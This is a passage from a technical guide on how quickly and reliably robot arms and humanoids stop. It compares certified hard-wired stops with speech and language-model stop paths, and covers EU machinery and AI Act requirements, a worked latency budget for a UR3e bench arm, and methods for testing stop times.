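| Part | Dangerous failures per billion hours |
|---|---|
| Light curtain | 20 |
| Safety relay that processes its signal | 10 |
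| Safeguard stop in the arm | 315 |
| Total | 345 |

The total, 345 dangerous failures per billion hours, is within the range for level d. That is one failure in about 330 years for a robot running day and night, or about three a year in a fleet of 1,000. Most of these failures would do no harm, because self-tests or routine inspections would find many of them before anyone walked through the curtain.

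The published failure rates depend on assumptions. One emergency-stop function on the older arms has a rate of 43.8 per billion hours if the engineer assumes that the contacts always open when the button is pressed, which the standard permits for contacts of this design. Without that assumption, the rate is 160. The rate alone does not determine the performance level. The lower figure falls in the range for level e, but the manufacturer rates the function at d.

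### Why a speech recogniser cannot inherit the rating

If a designer connects a speech recogniser to the arm's safeguard input, the arm will stop very reliably once it receives a stop signal. The arm's certificate does not cover whether the recogniser sends that signal.

As a rough estimate, if someone says "stop" once every 100 hours of operation and the recogniser misses one request in 100, it misses one request every 10,000 hours. That is 100,000 per billion hours, which is too many even for level a. Adding the arm's 315 per billion hours hardly changes the total.

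The relay and the arm account for 325 failures per billion hours, so the recogniser could add no more than 675 if the whole path is to stay in level d. At the same rate of use, that is one missed request in about 15,000. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about 44,000 requests in a row without a miss. The two spoken-stop tests described earlier had 3 and 30 requests. Even 44,000 successes would apply only to the voices, rooms and background noise in the test.

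This comparison favours the recogniser, because the failure rates in ISO 13849-1 describe electronic parts that break at random. A working recogniser can fail to recognise a shouted "stop", and it will probably fail on the same shout again. The standard addresses software faults through requirements on how engineers specify, write, review and test code, but nobody can review a neural network line by line against a specification of what "stop" sounds like. The same objection applies to a language model that monitors camera images, and its answer may also change with the wording of its instructions.

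Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card for a policy that runs on the robot's own computer, recommends three separate layers of protection around the policy. An embodied reasoning model, such as the company's ER planners, judges whether a task makes sense and is safe. Low-level controllers handle collision-free motion planning, balance and force. The certified stop circuit belongs to the last layer, which consists of safety mechanisms specific to the hardware.

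The card does not give a reaction time for any layer or explain which one takes precedence if they conflict. Google DeepMind evaluated the model mainly on stationary two-armed robots, and the card excludes the risks of mobile platforms and whole-body control. A company that puts the model on a walking humanoid therefore has to assess those risks itself.

### Connecting a software request

A language model can still use the certified circuit. If it detects a knife pointing at someone, its program can open a relay on a spare safeguard input. The arm's safety controller then brakes it, even if the policy or the ROS 2 motion software has frozen. The relay has to open both channels of the input, because the safety controller may treat a change in only one as a wiring fault. The relay should also open if the program crashes. This requires a watchdog, a circuit that keeps the relay closed only while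 it receives regular signals from the program.

The safety controller must let the arm move only when every input permits it. The table compares this rule with a faulty one that lets the arm move if either the scanner or the software permits it.

| Scanner | Software | Both must permit | Either may permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Permits motion | Runs | Runs |
| Clear | Requests a stop | Stops | Runs |
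| Detects a person | Permits motion | Stops | Runs |
| Detects a person | Requests a stop | Stops | Stops |

The faulty rule in the third row is the dangerous one, because it would make the robot depend on a vision-language model never mistaking a crouching person for a box. The rule may appeal to designers because scanners also stop the robot for trolleys and cardboard boxes, which the model could recognise as harmless.

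Software can also delay a stop without having any authority over it. If the scanner's signal passes through the planner's computer to be recorded before it reaches the arm, it has to wait for the processor. If the program freezes while the scanner reads "clear", the output may stay at "clear" after someone walks in. The scanner needs its own wires to the safety controller, and the computer can receive a copy of the signal.

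The reset needs the same separation. Universal Robots lets the integrator choose whether the arm resumes automatically after a safeguard stop or waits for a manual reset. Automatic resumption is reasonable only if nobody can stand undetected between the sensor and the arm. Otherwise the reset button belongs outside the hazardous area, where the operator can see all of it. On the older arms, a rise in voltage on the reset input clears the stop, so the planner's computer must not be connected to that input. The designer also has to keep the planner from calling network commands that unlock the arm after a fault, as with the resume command.

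### Certified worst case and typical time

On the older arms, for example, one button can have two stopping times because, according to Universal Robots, pressing it starts two safety functions at once. One brakes the joints under control and cuts the power once they stop. The other is a timer in each microprocessor that cuts the power after 524 milliseconds, whether or not the joints have stopped.

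| | Controlled braking | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| When the power goes off | At standstill | After 524 ms |
| Stopping time of a UR3 | About 300 ms at most | 1,250 ms in the worst case |
| Distance walked at 1.6 m/s | 0.48 m | 2.00 m |
| Circuit design | Category 2 | Category 3 |
| Dangerous failures per billion hours | 316 | 43.8 |

The longer time assumes that the monitoring of every joint fails at once while the arm is at full speed. The arm keeps moving until the timer expires, then needs another 726 milliseconds to halt. Such a failure is very unlikely, but the function with the longer time is about seven times less likely to fail dangerously. An integrator who needs its stronger circuit design has to allow for a person walking more than four times as far before the arm stops. The company left the choice to integrators but generally recommended using the safeguard stop's time, also about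 300 milliseconds for a UR3, because the emergency stop is not a safeguard.

These figures are for an earlier generation of arms than the UR3e that Sangchai and colleagues used, and the current manual gives the times for a current arm. The 1.41-second spoken stop took more than four times as long as the older UR3's realistic maximum, and even the average spoken stop took longer than that arm's worst case. The comparison is approximate because the start and end points of the spoken-stop timing are unknown.

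The stopping times in a robot's manual also depend on speed, load and how far the arm reaches. If a designer uses the time for a light load and then lets the policy pick up a heavy box, that time is no longer the worst case.

### Wireless stop buttons

A mobile robot can move away from a stop button on the wall, so a wireless button is useful. Because a single stop message might get lost, the transmitter sends a heartbeat that permits motion. Pressing the button ends this permission, and the receiver on the robot opens its safety outputs when it gets the stop message or when its timeout expires. The longest radio delay is therefore roughly the timeout plus the receiver's switching time.

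That timeout is 300 milliseconds on the rescue robot in *Athena* and 192 milliseconds on the safety link that Ding and colleagues gave their humanoid. Before braking starts, someone walking toward the robot covers 48 centimetres with the longer timeout and 31 with the shorter one, even if the person with the button reacts instantly.

A shorter timeout causes more needless stops. Suppose the transmitter sends 20 messages a second and the radio link loses 15% of them at random. A 300-millisecond timeout expires after about six losses in a row, which would happen about six times in an eight-hour shift. A 500-millisecond timeout expires after about ten, which would happen about once in 350 shifts, but it adds 32 centimetres of walking distance. Real losses also come in bursts, for example when a forklift blocks the signal, so this calculation underestimates the number of needless stops. A better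 antenna, a clearer radio channel or more frequent messages can reduce needless stops without adding delay.

A wireless button can also fail without a radio fault, if its battery runs out or an operator picks up the transmitter for a nearby robot. If the link is down, the robot must already be in a safe state, and the button should look inactive so that nobody relies on it. A wired button on the robot is still useful for anyone without the transmitter.

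### When cutting power is dangerous

Cutting power protects people from a robot whose electronics have failed, but it can also remove the force holding something up. An arm's certified stop circuit does not necessarily cover the gripper or other tool at its end. Universal Robots warns that its safety system neither protects nor monitors that tool. A suction gripper can drop a glass panel if the stop also switches off its pump. The designer can choose a gripper that stays closed without power, or keep the pump running on a separate supply during a stop. Neither choice suits every load, and a gripper that stays closed also keeps hold of a trapped finger.

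If an arm has pinned someone, its locked brakes may keep it pressing on them. Staff need a way to release the brakes that works without the planner, and they need to have practised using it. The arm can back away safely on its own only if the safety system knows which direction is clear, since the person may be caught between the arm and a shelf.

| Situation | Risk if the power goes off | Better stopped state |
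|---|---|---|
| Suction gripper carrying a load | The load falls | Arm still, suction on |
| Arm pressing someone against a table | The brakes hold the arm in place | Contact force released, then power off |
| Humanoid standing or walking | The robot falls | Stable stand, crouch or sit, then power off |
| Fault in the safety electronics of a fixed arm | The arm may leave its path while braking | Power off at once |

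A legged robot can fall when it loses power, which creates a new hazard. If a rigid body 1.3 metres tall, about the height of Ding and colleagues' Unitree G1, tips over from standing, its top hits the floor at about 6 metres a second. That is almost ten times the speed limit calculated earlier for an arm that strikes someone's chest. A real humanoid may fold at the knees and fall more slowly, but the designer still has to keep people away by at least the robot's height plus its stopping distance.

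A controlled stop keeps the robot from falling only while its batteries, joints and balance software work. An engineer therefore has to plan for the robot to settle into a stable position, and also for people to stay outside the area where it would land if it fell.

### No finished standard for robots that can fall

The trade article *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025* describes missing rules as one of the most commonly mentioned barriers to large-scale use of humanoids. It says that companies that deploy two-legged robots bear the risk of injury and damage from falls until there is a standard.

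ISO is developing that standard as ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In June 2026 it was a committee draft out for consultation, which comes before the public draft and the final vote. Novanta, which makes robot components and takes part in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. If that timeline holds, the standard will appear around mid-2028.

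The draft covers robots that move on legs, balancing wheels or by other means, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It leaves out household robots and those whose speed and direction a human operator controls entirely. A second part will deal with installing the robots for particular jobs. For now, no finished standard of this kind defines a safe stop for a humanoid, so a manufacturer has to justify its own choice through a risk assessment.

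A certified emergency stop is one of the issues in a lawsuit against Figure, the maker of the Helix robots. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reported that Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that Figure dismissed him days after he warned executives about its robots. According to a summary by the law firm DDG, he had recommended keeping a certified emergency-stop system and had objected when the company discontinued safety certification efforts. Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* lists the emergency-stop certification among the safety features that Figure allegedly removed or downgraded.

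Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* gives a slightly different account of the allegation, in which Gruendel pressed for an emergency-stop button to protect employees near the robots, and the company at first cooperated but then more or less abandoned the effort. The suit also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator and narrowly missed an employee.

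Figure denies the claims. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. No ruling or settlement appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the allegations remain unproven. If the company did drop the certification, buyers and employees would have had no independent assessment of how reliably the stop worked, though the robots could still have had a working stop.

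### What European law requires

In the European Union, machinery law governs how a workplace robot arm stops. The Machinery Directive of 2006 applies until 19 January 2027, and *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces it the next day.

Both laws require most machines to have an emergency stop that works in every operating mode. It must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and where necessary it may trigger protective movements, such as opening a gripper. Releasing the button must not restart the machine. Both laws also require the emergency stop to back up other protective measures rather than replace them.

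The new regulation adds rules for machines with self-evolving behaviour that work with some autonomy. These machines must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. For wireless control, the directive requires an automatic stop when correct signals no longer arrive. The regulation instead requires that a lost connection cause no hazardous situation, so a humanoid in mid-step could finish the step before stopping.

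Companies usually show that an industrial robot meets these requirements by following ISO 10218. The standard is voluntary but more specific than the law. It calls for an emergency stop and a protective stop on the robot, and for safety functions with stated reliability. The 2025 edition came out that February, and Europe has since adopted it, according to IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots*. The Slovak edition, *STN EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), includes a table that matches its clauses to the legal requirements. Clauses 5.4.1 and 5.4.4 cover the normal stop, 5.4.3 covers the operational stop, in which the motors may keep their power, and 5.2.8.5, 5.4.1 and 5.4.2 cover the emergency stop.

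Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and disregard its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

Article 14 of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI moved machinery to the part of the act where sector rules take over. The European Commission must now add the relevant requirements for high-risk AI, including those on human oversight, to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the aim is to reorganise the obligations without removing them, but that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

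| Rule | Does it apply to a language-model arm in an EU workplace? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Directive | Yes | Until 19 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | Yes | From 20 January 2027 |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Voluntary, but the usual way to show compliance | Published February 2025 |
| Oversight rules based on Article 14 | If the AI counts as high-risk, through the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

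Whether the AI counts as high-risk depends largely on what it does in the robot. The European Union's coming requirements apply to high-risk AI that is a safety component of a machine or is itself the machine. A language model that plans tasks is probably not a safety component if the arm's certified circuit handles every protective stop, but it probably is one if the designer also relies on it to detect people and stop the arm.

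That choice can also make third-party assessment compulsory. According to the European Parliament, the Machinery Regulation requires it for safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partially self-evolving behaviour. Lawyers may disagree about whether this includes a model that no longer changes after training. Limiting the model to requesting a stop avoids much of that disagreement.

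Neither Article 14 nor the emergency-stop rules in machinery law set a time limit in seconds. An arm that takes 1.5 seconds to stop could satisfy them in a fenced cell but not beside a workbench, where the risk assessment has to allow for a person one step away.

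## Building the latency budget and testing it

The law sets no time limit, so a designer has to work one out for each workplace, add up the delays on each stop path, and check the total on the real robot. The example here is a bench arm that hands cups to people.

### The arm and its time limit

The arm is a UR3e, which carries up to 3 kilograms and reaches 500 millimetres from its base, according to Universal Robots' *UR3e User Manual* (2024). A planner chooses the cup, and a learned policy moves the arm at up to half a metre a second. The arm brings the cup to a fixed point at the front of the bench and stays still while the person takes it. The danger is that someone arrives while the arm is still moving.

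A safety-rated scanner above the bench detects anyone who comes within 1.5 metres of the area that the arm, the gripper and the cup can reach. Once DGUV's 493 millimetres of allowances for a fine sensor are subtracted from that distance, the arm must stop within 0.63 seconds of detection, as calculated earlier. The arm's movement does not shorten this time, because the distance is measured from the edge of its whole working area.

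The same limit applies to every stop path because the person walks at the same speed no matter what triggers the stop. A stop triggered by a human observer does not need the sensor's allowances, but the limit without them is still only 0.94 seconds.

### The budget, stage by stage

Times in the table are in milliseconds. S marks a number from a manufacturer, M a number based on published measurements of people or robots, and A an assumption for this example.

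| Stop path | Detection | Processing | Transmission | Controller response | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner on the safety input | 100 (A) | 20 (A) | 0 (A) | 33 (S) | 300 (S) | 453 |
| Wired button | 1,420 (M) | 0 (A) | 0 (A) | 33 (S) | 300 (S) | 1,753 |
| Spoken keyword, recognised on the robot | 1,250 (M) + 400 (A) | 100 (A) | 30 (A) | 26 (M) | 300 (A) | 2,106 |
| Planner with a camera | 51 (M) | 9,300 (M) | included in processing | 26 (M) | 300 (A) | 9,677 |

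For the hard-wired paths, the budget allows 33 milliseconds for controller response, as Universal Robots (2018) recommends for its older arms. It allows 300 milliseconds for braking, which matches the realistic maximum for the older UR3. On the UR3e, the stopping-time limit can hold braking to the same 300 milliseconds.

Changing that setting changes the whole budget. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) lists the safety presets of a UR10e, a larger arm. One preset limits the stopping time to 300 milliseconds and the tool speed to 0.75 metres a second, while the least restrictive preset allows 1 second and 5 metres a second. With a 1-second stop, the scanner path in the example would take 1,153 milliseconds and exceed its limit by more than half a second.

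The button row uses the slow response, two standard deviations above the average, from the experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues. The keyword row subtracts 170 milliseconds for the hand movement and adds 400 for saying the word. The planner row uses the 95th-percentile latency, including network delay, for Claude Haiku 4.5 with a trimmed history in the Fraunhofer test. If the person appears just after the model has started a turn, the wait could be almost twice as long.

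The camera delay and the controller response for the software paths come from *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, which measured both on a two-armed robot. An image reached the computer 50.5 milliseconds after the camera captured it. The arm followed a command after 15.3 ± 5.4 milliseconds, and the table uses that average plus twice the spread.

| Stop path | Margin against 630 ms | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 177 ms to spare | Protection |
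| Wired button | 1,123 ms too slow | Backup |
| Spoken keyword | 1,476 ms too slow | Convenience |
| Planner | 9,047 ms too slow | Convenience |

Some of the scanner's spare time has to cover the tolerance that Pilz includes in a calculated response time. A 10% tolerance would add 45 milliseconds and leave 132 spare.

A path counts as protection only if it meets the time limit in the worst case and has a safety rating from sensor to brakes. The button is required anyway, but the designer can't rely on it to protect the person who arrives early. The keyword can still stop the arm from picking up the wrong cup, and the planner can check the cup before the arm leaves the shelf.

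### What to change when a path is too slow

The table shows what each remedy does in the example. It includes a fifth path, in which the policy itself is supposed to hold the arm back when the camera shows a person.

| Change | Path | Before | After | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the arm's speed | Button, alert observer | 733 ms | 583 ms | Yes, but not for a slow observer |
| Enlarge the distance from 1.5 to 3.3 m | Button, slow observer | 1,753 ms against 630 | 1,753 ms against 1,754 | Just |
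| Move speech recognition on board | Spoken keyword | 3,056 ms | 2,106 ms | No |
| Shorten chunks from 50 commands to 10 and compute them during motion | Policy | 1,777 ms | 777 ms | No |
| Give the job to the scanner | Any of the others | 733 ms or more | 453 ms | Yes |

Halving the speed saves 150 milliseconds on every path, because an arm with the same deceleration brakes in half the time. The alert observer, who reacts in 0.40 seconds, then appears to meet the limit. But the designer cannot choose who will be watching, and the slow observer still needs 1,603 milliseconds.

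A much lower speed might make contact tolerable, which matters if the arm is to put the cup into the person's hand. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) calculates that a UR10e may move at up to 130 millimetres a second where it could clamp someone and up to 260 where the body part can move away. The lighter UR3e would have different limits.

Each extra 16 centimetres of distance allows another 100 milliseconds. The planner would need almost exactly 16 metres, which is too long for a bench.

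Moving the recogniser on board saves 950 milliseconds in the keyword path, but even an instant recogniser would miss the limit, because noticing the danger and saying the word already take 1,650 milliseconds. A local planner would also be quicker than an online one. The local model in the Fraunhofer test had a 95th-percentile response time of 2.4 seconds with a trimmed history, which would cut the planner's total to 2,777 milliseconds, but it broke the safety rules far more often.

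Shorter chunks help only when the policy has to react, not when a stop clears the queue. Combined with half speed, they bring the policy path down to 627 milliseconds, which is 3 milliseconds under the limit. That margin is too small to cover tolerances, and the policy might not stop for a person at all.

If the required distance does not fit the room, ISO requires a change to the design. A designer who only adjusts the existing safeguard can go back to calculating the distance, but one who picks a different safeguard or alters the machine has to first reassess whether the safeguard suits the hazard. Replacing the scanner with a camera program therefore means repeating the whole assessment, even if the camera program looks faster.

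### Timing the stop at the arm

A software log is the easiest record to get but the least useful for judging how quickly a robot stops. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) recommends measuring from the command to the actual motion, because filtering, the robot's physical response and video feedback can take longer than computing. In *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, for example, a faster version of the policy cut computing time from 61.6 to 22.0 milliseconds, but the camera and the arm's response to a command still took about 66 milliseconds.

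An external trigger gives the test a clear start. *Physical Atari* (2026) describes a robot that plays video games with a real joystick. The test program starts a timer when it shows a marker on the screen and stops the timer when the joystick's wires carry the right signal. The delay averaged about 165 milliseconds over 30 trials for each pair of actions. It included the display, the camera, image processing and the mechanism, but not the neural network that normally chooses the move.

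For the bench arm, the trigger depends on the path:

- For the scanner, an actuator pushes a test object into the field.
- For the button, an actuator presses it. People's reaction times need a separate experiment.
- For the keyword, a loudspeaker plays a recorded "stop" and a lamp lights at the start of the word.
- For the planner, a dummy moves into the camera's view.

Filming both the lamp and the arm with one high-speed camera avoids the need to match clocks. The error then comes from the interval between frames and from the person who marks the first visible response, as *Teleopit* (2026) notes for its own video measurements. The interval is 33 milliseconds at 30 frames a second and about 4 at 240.

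Timing the separate stages requires synchronised clocks. *Demonstration of real-time event camera to collaborative robot communication* (2024) reports a delay of 110 milliseconds between a hand movement and the arm's response. The researchers could not measure the delay on one network link because they had no way to synchronise the camera's clock with the computer's. A tester should therefore measure the whole stop first, then time each stage.

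*Toward Real-Time VLAs* describes a rig for breaking down the latency. A screen shows the computer's time as a code while the arm swings gently back and forth with a marker on its end. One camera films both. The code gives the true time of each image, and the lag between the commanded swing and the filmed swing gives the arm's response time.

*ExtremControl* (2026) uses a similar comparison without internal timestamps. It aligns the filmed movements of an operator and a humanoid, and measured a lag of 54 milliseconds with wired motion capture. This method also works on published videos of other robots. However, it measures the robot's lag during a continuing movement, so it leaves out braking and cannot replace a stop test.

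The sensor must also be on the part that could do harm. *Cybernetic Android Avatar "Yui"* (2026) reports motion-capture measurements of one robot's delay, which was 0.38 seconds at the jaw and 0.87 seconds at the arm. The two parts have different control systems. On the bench arm, the gripper needs its own test if people rely on it to release a trapped finger.

### A test at the worst speed, load and reach

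*Maintain safe distance* (2021), a protocol from COVR, a project on the safety of collaborative robots, describes how to test an arm with a protective sensor. Where a person would enter, the tester places a wire encoder, which measures distance by the length of thin wire pulled from it. The tester then attaches the wire's free end to the point on the robot that is nearest the encoder and moving fastest. The protocol recommends at least 1,000 readings a second and a resolution of a hundredth of the expected braking distance, or 2.7 millimetres for a distance of 270 millimetres.

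The robot first warms up for an hour with its final program, tools and safety settings. The tester records one movement without a stop, then repeats it and triggers the sensor at different points along the way. Nobody can predict which point gives the worst stop, so the tester starts with widely spaced points and adds more where the results are worst. The tester repeats each case ten times. Timing ends when the measured speed first reaches zero, because an arm with flexible joints may sway afterwards.

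The arm passes if the sensor is far enough away. In the protocol's example, the sensor is at 1.85 metres on the measuring line:

required position = arm's final position + allowances + 1.6 × stopping time

When the stop takes 0.49 seconds, the required position is 0.81 + 0.25 + 0.784 = 1.844 metres, and the test passes by 6 millimetres. In the next run the stop takes 0.53 seconds, the required position rises to 1.898 metres, and the same installation fails.

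Doosan Robotics' *Measurement Methods and Conditions* describes controlled-stop tests of the base and shoulder joints at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, reach and load, all of which affect braking. The company stops the shoulder and elbow during a downward movement, when gravity works against the brakes. It also warns that moving several joints together can lengthen the stop, so testing one joint at a time may miss the worst case.

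For the bench arm, the worst case is a 3-kilogram load at full stretch, even if the cups weigh 300 grams, unless something prevents the policy from picking up a heavier object. COVR also requires tests at the robot's maximum speed if no safety function monitors the speed. This matters more with a learned policy because there is no fixed program in which a tester could look up the speeds.

### Repeating the test while the software is in trouble

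A stop that works on a quiet computer may be slow on a busy one. The tester should repeat the measurements under at least these four conditions:

| Condition | How to create it | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|
| Planner busy | Start the longest planning request with all routine programs running | Scanner and button times do not change, and the keyword stays within its own budget |
| Network slow | Add 200 ms of delay, then drop 15% of messages, then unplug the cable | Scanner and button times do not change, and the arm holds when its command timeout expires |
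| Queue full | Trigger the stop just after a full chunk arrives | No old command runs, either after the stop or after the restart |
| Process crashed | End the planner, policy and speech programs one at a time, then freeze each one instead | Scanner and button still work, and the arm stops when commands cease |

Ending a program and freezing it are different tests. When a program ends, the operating system usually closes its connections, and other programs can detect this at once. A frozen program leaves its connections open, so only a heartbeat or a timeout reveals the fault.

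The scanner belongs in these tests even though its wiring is meant to bypass all the software. The budget is based on that bypass, and a test can show whether an installer has routed the signal through the planner's computer instead.

Testing four paths under five conditions (normal operation and four faults), with ten repeats of each combination, requires 200 stops. Repeating these at three trigger points raises the total to 600, which takes ten hours at one minute per stop. COVR suggests automating the procedure when there are many cases.

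### Why the average is the wrong number

If nine stops of the bench arm take between 440 and 460 milliseconds and one takes 510, the slowest-of-ten rule in ISO 13855 gives a response time of 510. An average would understate the response time for a person who walks up during a slow stop.

*Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) makes this mistake. Its experimenters timed a robot while people walked into the high-risk zone, with 20 zone changes in each of two tests. The paper concludes that stopping in time "can be guaranteed" because the average stop times were below the calculated 85.8 milliseconds to a collision, but some individual stops may have taken longer. The timing also started only when the system sent its warning, so it left out the cameras' detection time.

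Medians have the same weakness. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* reports a median of 0.22 seconds from contact to a full stop for a UR10e with a touch-sensitive skin, but half the stops took at least that long.

The spoken stop that Sangchai and colleagues timed at 1.41 ± 0.14 seconds shows how much the choice of number matters. Suppose that ± means one standard deviation and that the times follow a normal distribution:

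| Measure | Stop time | Distance walked at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.41 s | 2.26 m |
| Slowest of ten, on average | 1.63 s | 2.60 m |
| 99th percentile | 1.74 s | 2.78 m |
| 99.9th percentile | 1.84 s | 2.95 m |

The 99th percentile is the average plus 2.33 standard deviations, and one stop in a hundred takes longer. On these assumptions, about a quarter of the stops would exceed 1.5 seconds, the upper bound that Sangchai and colleagues give in their conclusion.

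Even the slowest of ten stops is not a true maximum, because under the same conditions the eleventh has a one-in-eleven chance of being slower than all ten. This is usually acceptable for a mechanical brake, because the times vary little and the designer adds a tolerance. But software delays can have a long tail. Suppose a speech service answers in 0.8 seconds 19 times out of 20 and in 4 seconds the other time. The average is 0.96 seconds, and ten trials have a 60% chance of including no slow answer.

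A tester needs 299 trials to be 95% confident of having seen at least one stop slower than the 99th percentile. A report on the keyword path should give the number of trials and the average, 99th-percentile and slowest times, and state where timing starts and ends.

### Counting the stops that never happen

An average stop time usually covers only the attempts that worked. Missed stops need their own count, and the tester has to decide beforehand when a late stop counts as a miss. If there are no misses in n independent trials, the highest miss rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is:

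p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a miss | Highest compatible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The first row matches the three recognised stops in the test by Sangchai and colleagues. A recogniser that missed more than half of all requests could still have passed that test. With 300 trials, a single miss would raise the bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%. The formula is not valid if testers restart the count after a miss.

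Even 300 clean trials do not qualify the keyword path for a safety rating, because a miss rate of 1% is far too high, as the earlier comparison with performance levels showed. Testing alone could not establish the scanner path's rating either. That path might fail dangerously once in 330 years, so a day of flawless stops provides almost no information about it. Its rating comes from the analysis of parts and circuit design described earlier.

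### Results that point to a bad design

Some results call for a redesign even if every stop meets the limit:

- *The hard-wired stop slows down when the planner is busy.* Part of the path runs through the planner's computer.
- *The stop times form two separate groups.* A program may be polling at long intervals, or a lost message may be waiting for a second attempt.
- *The log records a stop while the encoder still shows movement.* The software is reporting that it sent the command, not that the arm has halted.
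- *The arm moves on restart before the camera has delivered a new image.* An old command has survived in one of the queues.
- *Pulling out the network cable makes the arm continue smoothly to the end of its movement.* The timeout is off, too long or not active during the movement.
- *Staff can avoid needless stops only by lengthening a timeout.* The normal delays are too large for the job, and the longer timeout uses up time that the budget has given to braking.

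In each case the tester should find the cause before repeating the run, because a second run can pass by chance while the cause, such as a shared computer or a leftover command, is still present.

### What requires a new test

SICK, a German sensor maker that sells stop-time measurements, calls for them before a machine first goes into service, after major changes, and when parts such as brakes are likely to have worn. Omron, an automation equipment maker that offers similar tests, suggests testing the protective sensors themselves every 12 months for Type 2 devices and every 6 months for Type 4, which has stricter fault-handling requirements. Both companies have a commercial interest in frequent testing, but worn brakes do lengthen stops.

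An arm that monitors its own stopping performance needs less testing. According to Universal Robots' *Testing Stopping Performance*, owners need no periodic stopping tests if protection is based on the stop-time or stop-distance safety functions. This exemption covers the arm's braking, but not a scanner that someone has knocked out of position, or the keyword and planner paths.

COVR requires revalidation after any change to the robot's program, and recommends backing up the tested version and locking the controls. This rule is hard to apply when a planner produces a new sequence for every request. The practical solution is to validate the hard-wired stop at the highest speed and load the safety settings permit, so that no plan can exceed the tested conditions. The software paths need retesting whenever the software changes.

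| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New planner or policy model | All software paths under full load, queue clearing and restart; a short check of the scanner and button |
| New network, router or server | Online speech or planning, wireless buttons and every timeout |
| New tool | Braking, the arm's reach and therefore the distance, and what the tool does during a stop |
| Heavier payload | Braking at full speed and reach, and any contact limits |
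| New safety settings | Every hard-wired path |

An online provider may update a model without the robot's owner changing anything. The owner can keep the model at one version where the provider allows it and log the planner's response times every day. If the slowest response times drift, the owner needs to measure the software paths again rather than rely on the old measurements.
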